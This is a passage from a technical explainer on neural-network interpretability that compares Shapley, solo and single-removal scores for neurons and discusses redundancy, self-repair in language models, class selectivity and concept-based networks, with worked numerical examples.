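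The single-removal score compares the intact network, which includes every term, with a network that has lost all the terms involving unit i. It is therefore the sum of those terms. For the Shapley score, we can treat each term as a small game of its own, in which the group T earns m(T) if all its members are on. As in the three-neuron game, the axioms divide m(T) equally among the members, give everyone else nothing, and let us add up the small games:

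$$\text{solo}_i=m(\{i\}),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|},\qquad \text{single removal}_i=\sum_{T\ni i}m(T)$$

So the three scores differ only in how much of each interaction they assign to a unit: none of it, an equal share, or all of it. All three scores are equal for a unit without interactions, such as c.

If units interact only in pairs, a unit's Shapley score includes half of each of its interactions and is exactly midway between its solo and single-removal scores. For a, this is the midpoint of 40 and 0, and for d the midpoint of 0 and 40. In such cases, using the midpoint saves a lot of computation, since solo and single-removal scores for n units take only about 2n measurements. For four copies, the midpoint is 20 but the Shapley score is 10, because the copies have interactions of +40 for every three of them and −40 for all four together, in addition to −40 for each pair.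 One copy's score is therefore 40 − 3 × 40/2 + 3 × 40/3 − 40/4 = 10.

Interactions among three or more units can push the Shapley score outside the range between the solo and single-removal scores. In the earlier example, a unit had solo and single-removal scores of 10 but a Shapley score of zero. That unit has an interaction of −30 with each of its two partners and a three-way interaction of +60. The single-removal score counts all three interactions in full, so they cancel and leave 10. The Shapley score counts half of each −30 and a third of the 60, which gives 10 − 30 + 20 = 0.

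Redundancy and dependence can also occur together. Yu (2025), in *Model Interpretability*, describes a game in which success requires the first unit and at least one of two substitutes. If success is worth 60 points, all three solo scores are 0, and the single-removal scores are 60, 0 and 0. The Shapley scores are 40, 10 and 10. The substitutes get 0 on both of the simpler measures, although the network gains nothing unless at least one of them is on.

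Some researchers define interactions by what happens when units are removed, which reverses the sign for pairs. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the interaction of two units is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each one separately. For a and b this is 40 − 0 − 0, or +40, so a positive value indicates redundancy. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity to look for cooperating neurons in language models that rank search results, but they interpret positive values as synergy and negative values as redundancy. Their formula also gives +40 for a and b, so as written it classifies duplicates as synergistic.

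### Near-duplicates and ceilings

Units can be redundant without being identical. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, mostly study scores for a model's inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to neurons. In one of their examples, eight units form two groups of four, and each group contributes only the highest value among its units that are on. The first group has one unit worth 4 and three worth 1, and the second has one worth 7 and three worth 6.

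The unit worth 7 has a Shapley score of only 2.5. It gets a quarter of the 6 points that any member of its group could supply, plus the 1 point that only it can add. The unit worth 4 scores higher, at 3.25, because its substitutes are much weaker. Single removal ranks the two units in the same order, with scores of 1 and 3, but the solo scores of 7 and 4 reverse it.

Chang and colleagues consider the stronger unit undervalued and propose a score that ignores negative interactions, which gives 7 and 4. This example has no positive interactions, so their score equals the solo score. The scores of all eight units add up to 32, although the whole network's output is only 11.

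Negative interactions can also arise between units that have different functions, if performance has a ceiling. Suppose a classifier scores a wrong answer 2 points above "zebra". One neuron detects stripes and another detects hooves, and each adds 3 points to the zebra score. Measured by accuracy on this image, they behave like duplicates, because either neuron alone makes the answer right and adding the other changes nothing. But if performance is the zebra's lead over the wrong answer, each neuron adds 3 points whether or not the other is on, and all three scores agree.

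Whether two units are redundant depends on the value function. When Dixit and colleagues removed a cluster of filters that drew teeth in their face-generating network, the network produced smiles with closed lips, and the faces still looked realistic. A value function that measured realism would show little loss, while one that compared pixels with the original picture would show a clear difference around the mouth.

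### Removing neurons and experts

Dixit and colleagues' best evidence of redundancy comes from small digit classifiers, although they present the results as evidence about regularisation. They split each network's 200 hidden neurons into the 40 with the highest Shapley scores and the other 160, and removed each group in turn. The full networks were more than 90% accurate, about 80 points above the 10% expected by chance.

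In networks trained without regularisation, removing the 160 low-scoring neurons reduced accuracy only slightly, so the top 40 alone contributed nearly 80 points above chance. Removing the top 40 instead left accuracy at 50%, so the other 160 alone contributed about 40 points. These contributions add up to almost 120 points, but the whole network has only 80, which implies an interaction of roughly −40. Part of this interaction may come from the ceiling on accuracy. In regularised networks, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to about chance, so the remaining neurons could not make up for any of the loss.

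The evidence from Mixtral 8x7B, the language model with 256 experts, is less clear. One expert had by far the highest Shapley score in the first layer. Removing it reduced accuracy by 16%, from an average of 87.8% over the tasks, while removing all seven other experts in the layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues take this to suggest that the model has redundant experts.

Measuring accuracy with all eight experts removed would show whether the seven are redundant or idle, which these two measurements can't. If accuracy fell close to zero, the seven would be capable substitutes for the eighth, because they keep accuracy above 70% by themselves. If it stayed above 70%, they would contribute nothing to these tasks with or without the eighth.

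Dixit and colleagues then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words, of which it normally solves about 65%. They removed experts in order of their Shapley scores for arithmetic:

- Removing the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved accuracy.
- Removing the five lowest reduced accuracy by 4% on average.
- Removing the 70 lowest, more than a quarter of all the experts, reduced it by 14%.
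- Removing the 40 highest reduced it to zero.

They suggest that low-scoring experts may be redundant with one another, but the small loss from removing these 70 is more consistent with experts that do little for maths problems, or whose work higher-scoring experts can also do. Exact duplicates have equal Shapley scores, so apart from sampling error, removing experts by score removes all the copies together. If these 70 had scored low because they shared an essential task, removing them all should have caused severe damage. The scores also correspond only loosely to the test, because they were computed on short sums and the test required reading.

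### Single and multiple lesions in a game-playing network

A large gap between the Shapley and single-removal scores can have causes other than duplicates. In the Space Invaders network, for example, neuron 0 ranked first by Shapley score but scored near zero by single removal. To explain its ranking, Fakhar and Hilgetag repeated both analyses on the network's 51 connections.

Neuron 0, one of six output neurons, stands for "no action". Its two decisive connections were an excitatory input from neuron −4 and an inhibitory loop from neuron 0 back to itself. If only the loop is cut, the input drives neuron 0 so strongly that the player stops acting and gets shot. Cutting the input alone or both connections does no harm, because the inhibition is needed only while the input is there.

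The three scores for these two connections follow from a simplified game in which freezing subtracts 100 points and happens only when the input is on and the loop is off.

| Connection | Solo score | Shapley score | Single-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from neuron −4 | −100 | −50 | 0 |
| Inhibitory loop | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The interaction is +100, so the two connections are the opposite of duplicates. The real measurements had the same pattern. Single lesions showed the loop as the most important connection and the input as unimportant, while the Shapley analysis gave the loop a high positive score and the input a large negative one. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured the interaction of every pair of connections. This pair had the strongest positive interaction, and a few others were strongly redundant. The interaction estimates used 100 orderings instead of 1,000, so they are noisier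 than the scores for single connections.

This explains the connections' ranking better than neuron 0's. Silencing the neuron cuts the loop and the input together, which is harmless. Its Shapley score can be high only if it makes a large difference in coalitions where other neurons are already off. It could be partly redundant with some of them, but Fakhar and Hilgetag measured interactions only between connections, so the cause of the neuron's mismatch is still unknown.

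### Backups that start working after an ablation

In the three-neuron game, the overlap is static, meaning b does the same thing whether a is on or off, and the rest of the network doesn't need both. In language models, a later unit often changes its output after an ablation and partly makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

The value function alone can't distinguish a backup from a static duplicate. Suppose a backup contributes nothing while the main unit is on and takes over all 40 points when the main unit is off. Every coalition then performs as it would with two static duplicates, so each unit again has a solo score of 40, a Shapley score of 20 and a single-removal score of 0. The difference is visible only in the units' activity in the intact network, where a static duplicate is active and a backup may be silent.

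Scores that rely on the intact network can therefore miss a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a silent backup and a useless unit can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect, so no score calculated from those three numbers can distinguish them. The Shapley score can, because the backup comes before the main unit in half of the orderings and gets credit each time.

The paper also gives the size of the effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. Removing the three attention heads that do most to supply the right name lowers that name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

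McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they compared each layer's direct effect with how far the logit of the model's answer fell under resample ablation of that layer. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to that logit.

For most layers, the ablation did less damage than the direct effect would suggest, even though it can also disrupt later layers. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. This model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the reason models learn backups.

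### How much of self-repair is redundancy?

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models running on ordinary text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits but removing it lowers the right word's logit by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head, and for some heads with a large direct effect, that effect hardly predicted how much the logit fell when the head was removed.

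Part of the repair had nothing to do with backups. Before a language model calculates its logits, it divides its internal signal by the signal's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. For example, if the right word has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the amplification is 2%, then the logit changes by

$$0.02\times 10-1.02\times 0.5=-0.31$$

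instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they regard the figure as rough. It can create small negative interactions between units with unrelated functions, so a slight negative interaction in a language model is weak evidence of redundancy.

They also traced some of the repair to neurons that partly cancel earlier units. Suppose a head P adds 10 points and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 7. Removing P then lowers the total by only 3 points, because N no longer subtracts its 7.

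| Unit | Solo score | Shapley score | Single-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6.5 | 3 |
| N | 0 | −3.5 | −7 |

P's scores fall from left to right, as a duplicate's do, even though we can see from N's own scores that N can't replace P. A negative interaction means redundancy only if both units are useful, so it helps to check the partner's score too.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from this kind of standing opposition. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for a true statement to the value for a false one, or the reverse, rather than just switching the neurons off. At each step, they measured how other units' contributions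 changed.

As the signal weakens, a backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise, while a unit that constantly opposes the signal should change in a straight line. Of 81 later units, 68 changed reliably in proportion to the signal, 52 against it and 16 with it. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the steps in between reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

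This is good evidence that many apparent backups were already at work before the ablation. It doesn't show that most repairing units are like this, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. Seven fitted the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

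Yet some backups in that model seem to be real substitutes. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads themselves also supply names in other kinds of text, and that they start doing so on this task when given the input the main heads normally receive. GPT-2 small may well contain both silent backups, which contribute nothing to the right answer in the intact network, and opposing units, which make that answer less likely.

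Parts of a network often oppose each other even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. But GPT-2 repairs itself and was one of the two families without this pattern, so this mechanism can't account for all self-repair.

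How much a model repairs also depends on its size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) removed name-supplying heads from six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, and compared the damage once the removed heads' direct effects added up to 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss and ended slightly above its original performance. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits.

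Most of the difference came from heads that lower the correct name's logit. Before any ablation, they lowered it by about 1.1 in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so an ablation could lift much less suppression in the largest model. Other heads also compensated less in the larger models. Heads with the same direct effect could therefore have single-removal scores near zero in a small model and close to their full effect in a large one. The trend also appeared in a second family of models, OPT, but both tests used the same kind of sentence.

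### Why interestingness indexes miss duplicates

Interestingness indexes can't reflect either kind of redundancy, because they rate each pattern separately. Suppose several neurons respond to the same four birds in the table of animals. Each neuron's support, stability and F1 stay the same however many such neurons there are. But its Shapley score falls with every added copy, and its single-removal score drops to zero once there are two.

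In networks built from formal concepts, the main problem is concepts that overlap heavily but remain separate, not exact duplicates. If the table had another column, "has a beak", with crosses for the same four birds, the new attribute would join the existing intent. There would still be eight concepts, and so no second neuron for the same birds.

For example, take a network with two concept neurons, one for "lays eggs, has feathers" and one for "lays eggs, has feathers, flies". The network answers "bird" if either is active. With both off, it never answers "bird", so it gets only the trout and the bat right. The first neuron alone adds four correct answers, the second alone adds three because it doesn't activate for the penguin, and both together add four.

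| Measure | Lays eggs, has feathers | Lays eggs, has feathers, flies |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for birds | 1 | 0.86 |
| Stability | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Solo score | 4 | 3 |
| Shapley score | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Single-removal score | 1 | 0 |

If the network didn't have the first neuron, the second neuron's Shapley score would be 3 instead of 1.5, but its F1 and stability would be the same. F1 ranks the neurons in the same order as the solo score here, which makes sense because it rates a concept as if it were the whole classifier. Stability ranks them in the opposite order, and its top-ranked neuron is the one the network could lose without any damage.

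Choosing concepts by their index can also make a network more redundant. Concepts that cover nearly the same objects have nearly the same F1, so they tend to rank next to each other. A designer who keeps the ten best, as Kuznetsov and Zueva did, could end up with several versions of one pattern. Each would have a high F1, but they would share the credit for the same correct answers, so their Shapley scores could all be low.

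## Why can an interesting neuron contribute little to any class?

A neuron can have a low Shapley score even if no other neuron overlaps with it, because its pattern may have little to do with the classes. Support and stability don't use class labels, so both can still be high for such a neuron.

Suppose there are eight objects, four positive and four negative. Unit A is active for three of each, and unit B is active for three positives and no negatives.

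| Object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| A active | × | × | × | | × | × | × | |
| B active | × | × | | × | | | | |

Let v be the accuracy of the best rule that uses only the available units. With no units, the rule has to give every object the same answer, so it gets 4 out of 8 right. Unit A alone doesn't improve on this, because half of the objects it responds to are positive and so are half of the others. Unit B alone gets 7 out of 8 right, missing only object 3. Adding A to B doesn't change this. Three of the four objects where only A is active are negative, so "negative" is still the best answer for them.

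A therefore adds nothing in either order and has a Shapley score of 0, while B adds 3/8 in both orders and scores 3/8. The three measures that ignore class labels all rank A above B.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Δ-stability | 4 | 1 |
| Class selectivity index | 0 | 1 |
| F1 for positives | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| Shapley score | 0 | 3/8 |

The indexes that use labels rank the units correctly, but A's F1 of 0.6 looks fairly good for a unit that improves nothing. Covering many positives raises F1, and a rule that called all eight objects positive would score 0.67.

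A scores exactly zero only because v is accuracy, which changes only when the best answer changes. A carries a little information when B is inactive, since an object with both units inactive is certainly negative. If v is instead the mutual information between the available units and the class, A scores 0.02 bits, still far below B's 0.57.

The example also lets the rule adapt to whichever units are available, while a trained network has fixed weights. Suppose a network outputs "positive" whenever A or B is active. Its accuracy is 5/8 with both units available and 7/8 with only B, so A's Shapley score is −1/8 and B's is 2/8. Training would normally reduce the weight on a unit like A, but if it doesn't, an uninformative unit can lower accuracy.

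### Units that are informative only together

A unit can contribute even if it is unrelated to the class by itself. Suppose C is active for objects 1, 2, 5 and 6, and D for objects 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each is active for two positives and two negatives, so each has a class selectivity of 0 and no mutual information with the class. But an object is positive exactly when only one of the two units is active, so the pair classifies all eight objects correctly.

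The best rule using either unit alone gets 4/8. Whichever unit comes second therefore adds 4/8, and each has a Shapley score of 1/4. C has an F1 score of 0.5, which ranks it below the useless unit A, at 0.6.

So weak class targeting explains a low Shapley score only if the unit also adds nothing in combination with others. A selectivity index can't show whether it does, because the index is the same for A and C.

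### Gains on one class and losses on another

A neuron can also affect individual classes a lot and still have an overall score near zero. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on the separate classes, weighted by $p_c$, the share of test examples that belong to class c. By additivity, the same is true of the Shapley scores:

$$v(S)=\sum_c p_c\,v_c(S)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i=\sum_c p_c\,\phi_i^{(c)}$$

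Here $v_c$ is the accuracy on class c, and $\phi_i^{(c)}$ is unit i's Shapley score for that accuracy. Suppose there are ten equally common digits. A neuron that contributes 30 points to accuracy on 3s and −30 points to accuracy on 5s has an overall score of 0, because its effects cancel. If it instead contributed 30 points on 3s and nothing elsewhere, its overall score would be 3, because that score is an average over all ten digits. With a thousand equally common classes, it would be 0.03.

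Dixit and colleagues computed a separate Shapley score for each digit in their handwritten-digit classifiers. Without regularisation, some neurons had positive scores for certain digits and negative scores for others. With L1 regularisation, the few neurons that mattered contributed strongly to many digits. The overall score would therefore hide more in the unregularised networks, where some of a neuron's positive and negative effects cancel.

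Dixit and colleagues call the mixed scores a suboptimal allocation of function, but some negative scores would occur in any network tested this way. With every hidden neuron set to zero, the network gives the same answer for every image. If that answer is 7, accuracy starts at 100% on 7s and 0% on every other digit. The intact network misclassifies a few 7s, so by efficiency the neurons' scores for 7 must add up to slightly less than zero. A neuron that moves the network away from always answering "7" can get a negative score for 7s even if the intact network depends on it. This artefact affects only one digit in each network, so it doesn't explain why mixed scores were more common without regularisation.

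They also correlated the neurons' scores for each pair of digits, in a network with 50 hidden neurons. The strongest correlations were between digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8. Neurons that helped with one digit in such a pair tended to help with the other, though one might have expected some to favour 4s at the expense of 9s. Perhaps the network has to detect the same strokes in both digits before it can tell them apart.

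The network also relied on more neurons for some digits than for others. Dixit and colleagues measured this with an entropy-based index, which is 1 if all neurons contribute equally and 0 if only one contributes. The index was highest for 9 and lowest for 1, which is little more than a straight line. It squares each contribution first, so a neuron that lowers accuracy counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. A high value could therefore mean that many neurons help with a digit, or that some help and others interfere.

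Removing groups of filters from larger networks can also improve accuracy on some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this for VGG-19 when 10% or 25% of a layer's filters were removed. Average accuracy across classes still fell, and the groups were too large to show which filters had been interfering with the classes that improved.

### The dispute over class selectivity

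Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They tested this by removing single neurons and by changing training, not by computing Shapley scores. Much of the disagreement came from averaging over classes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that class-selective units were no more important than others. They tested a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. The rank correlation between this rise and the unit's class selectivity index was 0.095 for digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet network,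 removing selective units raised the loss no more than removing unselective ones.

The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers would also tend to lower the correlation, because selectivity increased with depth while the damage from removing a unit decreased. The result is therefore better evidence that selectivity doesn't predict importance than that selective units are less important.

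Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can detect a unit that carries some information about many classes, and got similar results. So the weak relationship wasn't only due to the selectivity index failing to detect such units. But both analyses compared a unit's activity with how much removing the unit increased the network's overall loss, which averages over all classes.

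Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit changed accuracy on each class. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the Places version of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

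Removing a unit lowers overall accuracy less than it lowers accuracy on particular classes, mostly because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test images. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points, and the 50-point loss on waterfalls lowers it by 0.14. A few classes improved when a unit was removed, but only slightly, and they had no obvious connection to what the unit detected.

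No single unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1% in the three layers examined. In the last convolutional layer, however, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the units. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some classes will do badly by chance. Suppose a removal changed whether 5% of the images were classified correctly, with gains and losses equally likely. Each class has 200 test images, so its accuracy would typically change by 1.6 points, and the worst-hit class would lose about 5. Losses of 23 and 50 points are therefore much too large to be due to chance.

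Zhou and colleagues also compared single units with random combinations of units in the same layer. They removed each combination's contribution and left the rest of the layer's activity unchanged. Removing single units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random combinations did. This is good evidence that class-specific information is at least partly concentrated in single units.

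In the Places version of AlexNet, removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. Both results make sense if selective units affect fewer classes. Removing a unit that lowers one class's accuracy by 20 points does a fifth of the overall damage of removing one that lowers 100 classes' accuracy by 1 point each. Weight size predicted both kinds of damage, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be why pruning by weight size works well.

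A unit's selectivity for each class only partly predicts which class is harmed most by removing the unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Classifiers that used other descriptions of the unit's activity did about equally well.

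Removing one unit at a time can understate the importance of selective units if several respond to the same class. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss would most reduce accuracy on a particular class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing ten random units made almost no difference. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another study that found no benefit from selectivity when removing single units but a mild benefit when removing several together.

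### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit shows whether a trained network uses it, but not whether the network could have learned to work without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

$\overline{SI}$ is the average class selectivity index of the units. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. Each setting had 20 networks, which started training from different random weights.

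Penalising selectivity in ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs (Tiny ImageNet), reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 at the best setting and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. When selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2%.

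Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting. At the strongest, ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%. Most units were still active on at least 80% of images when accuracy had already started to fall, so units going silent on most images did not cause the drop.

The penalty doesn't measure the selectivity of combinations of units, so selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sum of activations with the highest selectivity. In general, a stronger penalty lowered this maximum too, so not all of the selectivity had shifted. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where combinations of units could still be highly selective when the units themselves weren't.

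Units with low selectivity can still carry information about the class. Units C and D both have a selectivity of 0, but together they identify the class perfectly. Morcos and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. Units in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class than units in networks without it.

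So the training experiments are compatible with the finding that an ordinary network relies on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms. A network can learn to recognise bedrooms without such a unit, but one that has learned to use it may do badly if that unit is removed. Leavitt and Morcos's results are also limited to image classifiers. They note that earlier studies of language models disagreed. In one, removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing other units. In another, removing a well-known neuron that tracked whether a review was positive had no clear effect.

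The effect of selectivity also depends on when and how one measures it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data). It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, in which training for more selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, while training for less made them more resistant to natural distortions of the images. A neuron could therefore contribute positively to one kind of resistance and negatively to the other, just as it can for two classes.

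### Do neurons in language models have one job each?

Polysemantic neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated. If most neurons were polysemantic, an interestingness score for one of a neuron's patterns could easily fail to reflect how the neuron affects the output. Several studies from 2026 suggest that polysemantic neurons are less common in language models than many researchers had believed.

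Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into more interpretable parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these estimates depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

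*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. It promoted the word "John" in both, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron didn't mention "John".

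This neuron would look unselective if the classes were computing and religion, but useful if the class were "the next word is John". A neuron can therefore have a clear function and still contribute nothing to the classes a researcher has chosen, so a low score for those classes isn't evidence that the neuron is polysemantic.

A neuron with a single function may also have little effect on most inputs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each point in the text, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Because the neurons they switched off differed from word to word, this suggests that a typical neuron matters for only a small share of words, not that 92% of neurons are useless. Such a neuron's Shapley score would be low when averaged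 over a large mixed text, even if the neuron were essential for a few words.

Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have either one function or one that matters far more than the others, though some are genuinely polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test of weak activations on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each word or word fragment. The largest needed 21.5%, which was about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a larger model may divide the credit for each word among many more of them.

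### Networks built from formal concepts

In networks built from formal concepts, designers choose the patterns by their interestingness, so we can test directly whether interesting patterns make a better network. But the published experiments measure the accuracy of whole networks, not the contribution of each concept.

Kuznetsov and Zueva (2026) compared two ways of selecting 5 to 20 concepts. One took the most frequent concepts (those with the highest support). The other discarded concepts with low Δ-stability and then took the most frequent of the rest. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached on the three datasets where the choices differed.

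| Dataset | Objects | Classes | Frequency | Δ-stability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | 101 | 7 | 0.8000 | 0.8707 |
| Soybean | 47 | 4 | 0.8263 | 0.9474 |
| Iris | 150 | 3 | 0.8167 | 0.8317 |

On the other four datasets, the two methods chose the same concepts, because the most frequent ones were also stable. Those datasets therefore can't be used to tell which method is better. Two of the remaining three show a clear difference, but the datasets are small. A gap of 0.12 on Soybean is fewer than six plants out of 47, and a gap of 0.015 on Iris is about two flowers out of 150. Zoo provides stronger evidence than its peak figures alone, because Δ-stability did better at every number of concepts. With 16 concepts, its accuracy was 0.8634, compared with 0.7448 for the other method.

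The advantage on Zoo may arise because stable concepts depend less on which animals happen to be in the data. It can't come from choosing concepts for their link to the classes, since Δ-stability ignores the classes. A stable concept can still be useless for the classification, as unit A is.

It would also be hard to assign a Shapley score to each concept in these networks, because the concepts don't act as separate neurons that one could switch off, despite the paper's title, *Interpretable GNN with Stable Concepts as Neurons*. The method uses the concepts to link objects, and one part of the network processes information along these links. A second part uses the similarity of the objects' attributes instead of the concepts. How much this second part contributes to the accuracy is unknown, because Kuznetsov and Zueva didn't report results for it alone.

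Even in a network where each concept has its own neuron, high accuracy wouldn't show that every concept contributes. The neurons' Shapley scores add up to the accuracy they gain together, a property called efficiency. If ten neurons raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.87, each could contribute 0.037, or one could contribute all 0.37 and the others nothing. Some could have negative scores if others made up for them. The pair A and B has an accuracy of 7/8, and all of the improvement over chance comes from B.

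Comparisons between sets have the same problem. A single better concept could explain why one set of ten concepts gives an accuracy 0.07 higher than another. On Zoo, the best network with stable concepts had ten of them, and it was slightly more accurate than with 16. If the longer list included the same ten, the six extra concepts together did not improve accuracy, even though they had passed the same stability test.

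Kuznetsov and Zueva's 2024 networks have a neuron for each concept. Choosing the concepts by F1 rather than accuracy made little difference to these networks. Kuznetsov and Zueva conclude that the difference was not significant, but they don't report a statistical test or how much the results vary between training runs.

A useful concept can also score low on both indexes, because they treat it only as a sign that the objects it covers belong to the class. A concept that covers all the rejected loans and no others would get an accuracy of 0 and an F1 of 0 for approved loans. Yet a network could classify every loan correctly using only the neuron for this concept, by giving it a negative weight. An uninteresting neuron can therefore have the highest Shapley score in the network.

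*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) has both formal concepts and a table of Shapley scores, but the scores are for the network's four inputs, not for neurons or concepts. The inputs are the months since a person's last blood donation, their number of donations, the amount of blood given, and the months since their first donation. The network has five ReLU neurons and predicts whether the person will donate again. Schmitt calculates the scores separately for groups of people whose data activate the same set of neurons, because the network is linear in its inputs within each group.

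The table still shows how positive and negative scores can cancel. The time since the last donation scores 0.044, −0.075, 0.062, −0.101 and 0.081 in the five main groups. These are large compared with the other scores, but their plain average is only 0.002. The time since the first donation never scores above 0.054, but its scores are all positive and average 0.027. Averaging over the groups would therefore rank it well above the time since the last donation, even though the time since the last donation usually has the larger effect.

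Schmitt also ranks concepts, which here are sets of input combinations, by several measures. One is "relative power", the share of the network's weights that a concept accounts for. The top concept by relative power accounts for 19% of the weights but is only 55% accurate for the people it applies to. The top concept by accuracy accounts for 0.4% of the weights and is 72% accurate. However, this second concept applies to just 33 people, and its precision and recall imply that 22 or 23 of them were donors. Predicting "donor" for all of them would therefore be right at least two-thirds of the time, which is close to the concept's 72%.

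## How can one find the cause of a particular mismatch?

A neuron can respond to an interesting pattern and still have a Shapley score near zero because it shares its function with other neurons, because the pattern is unrelated to the classes, or because the score is a bad estimate. A short series of tests can usually distinguish these causes.

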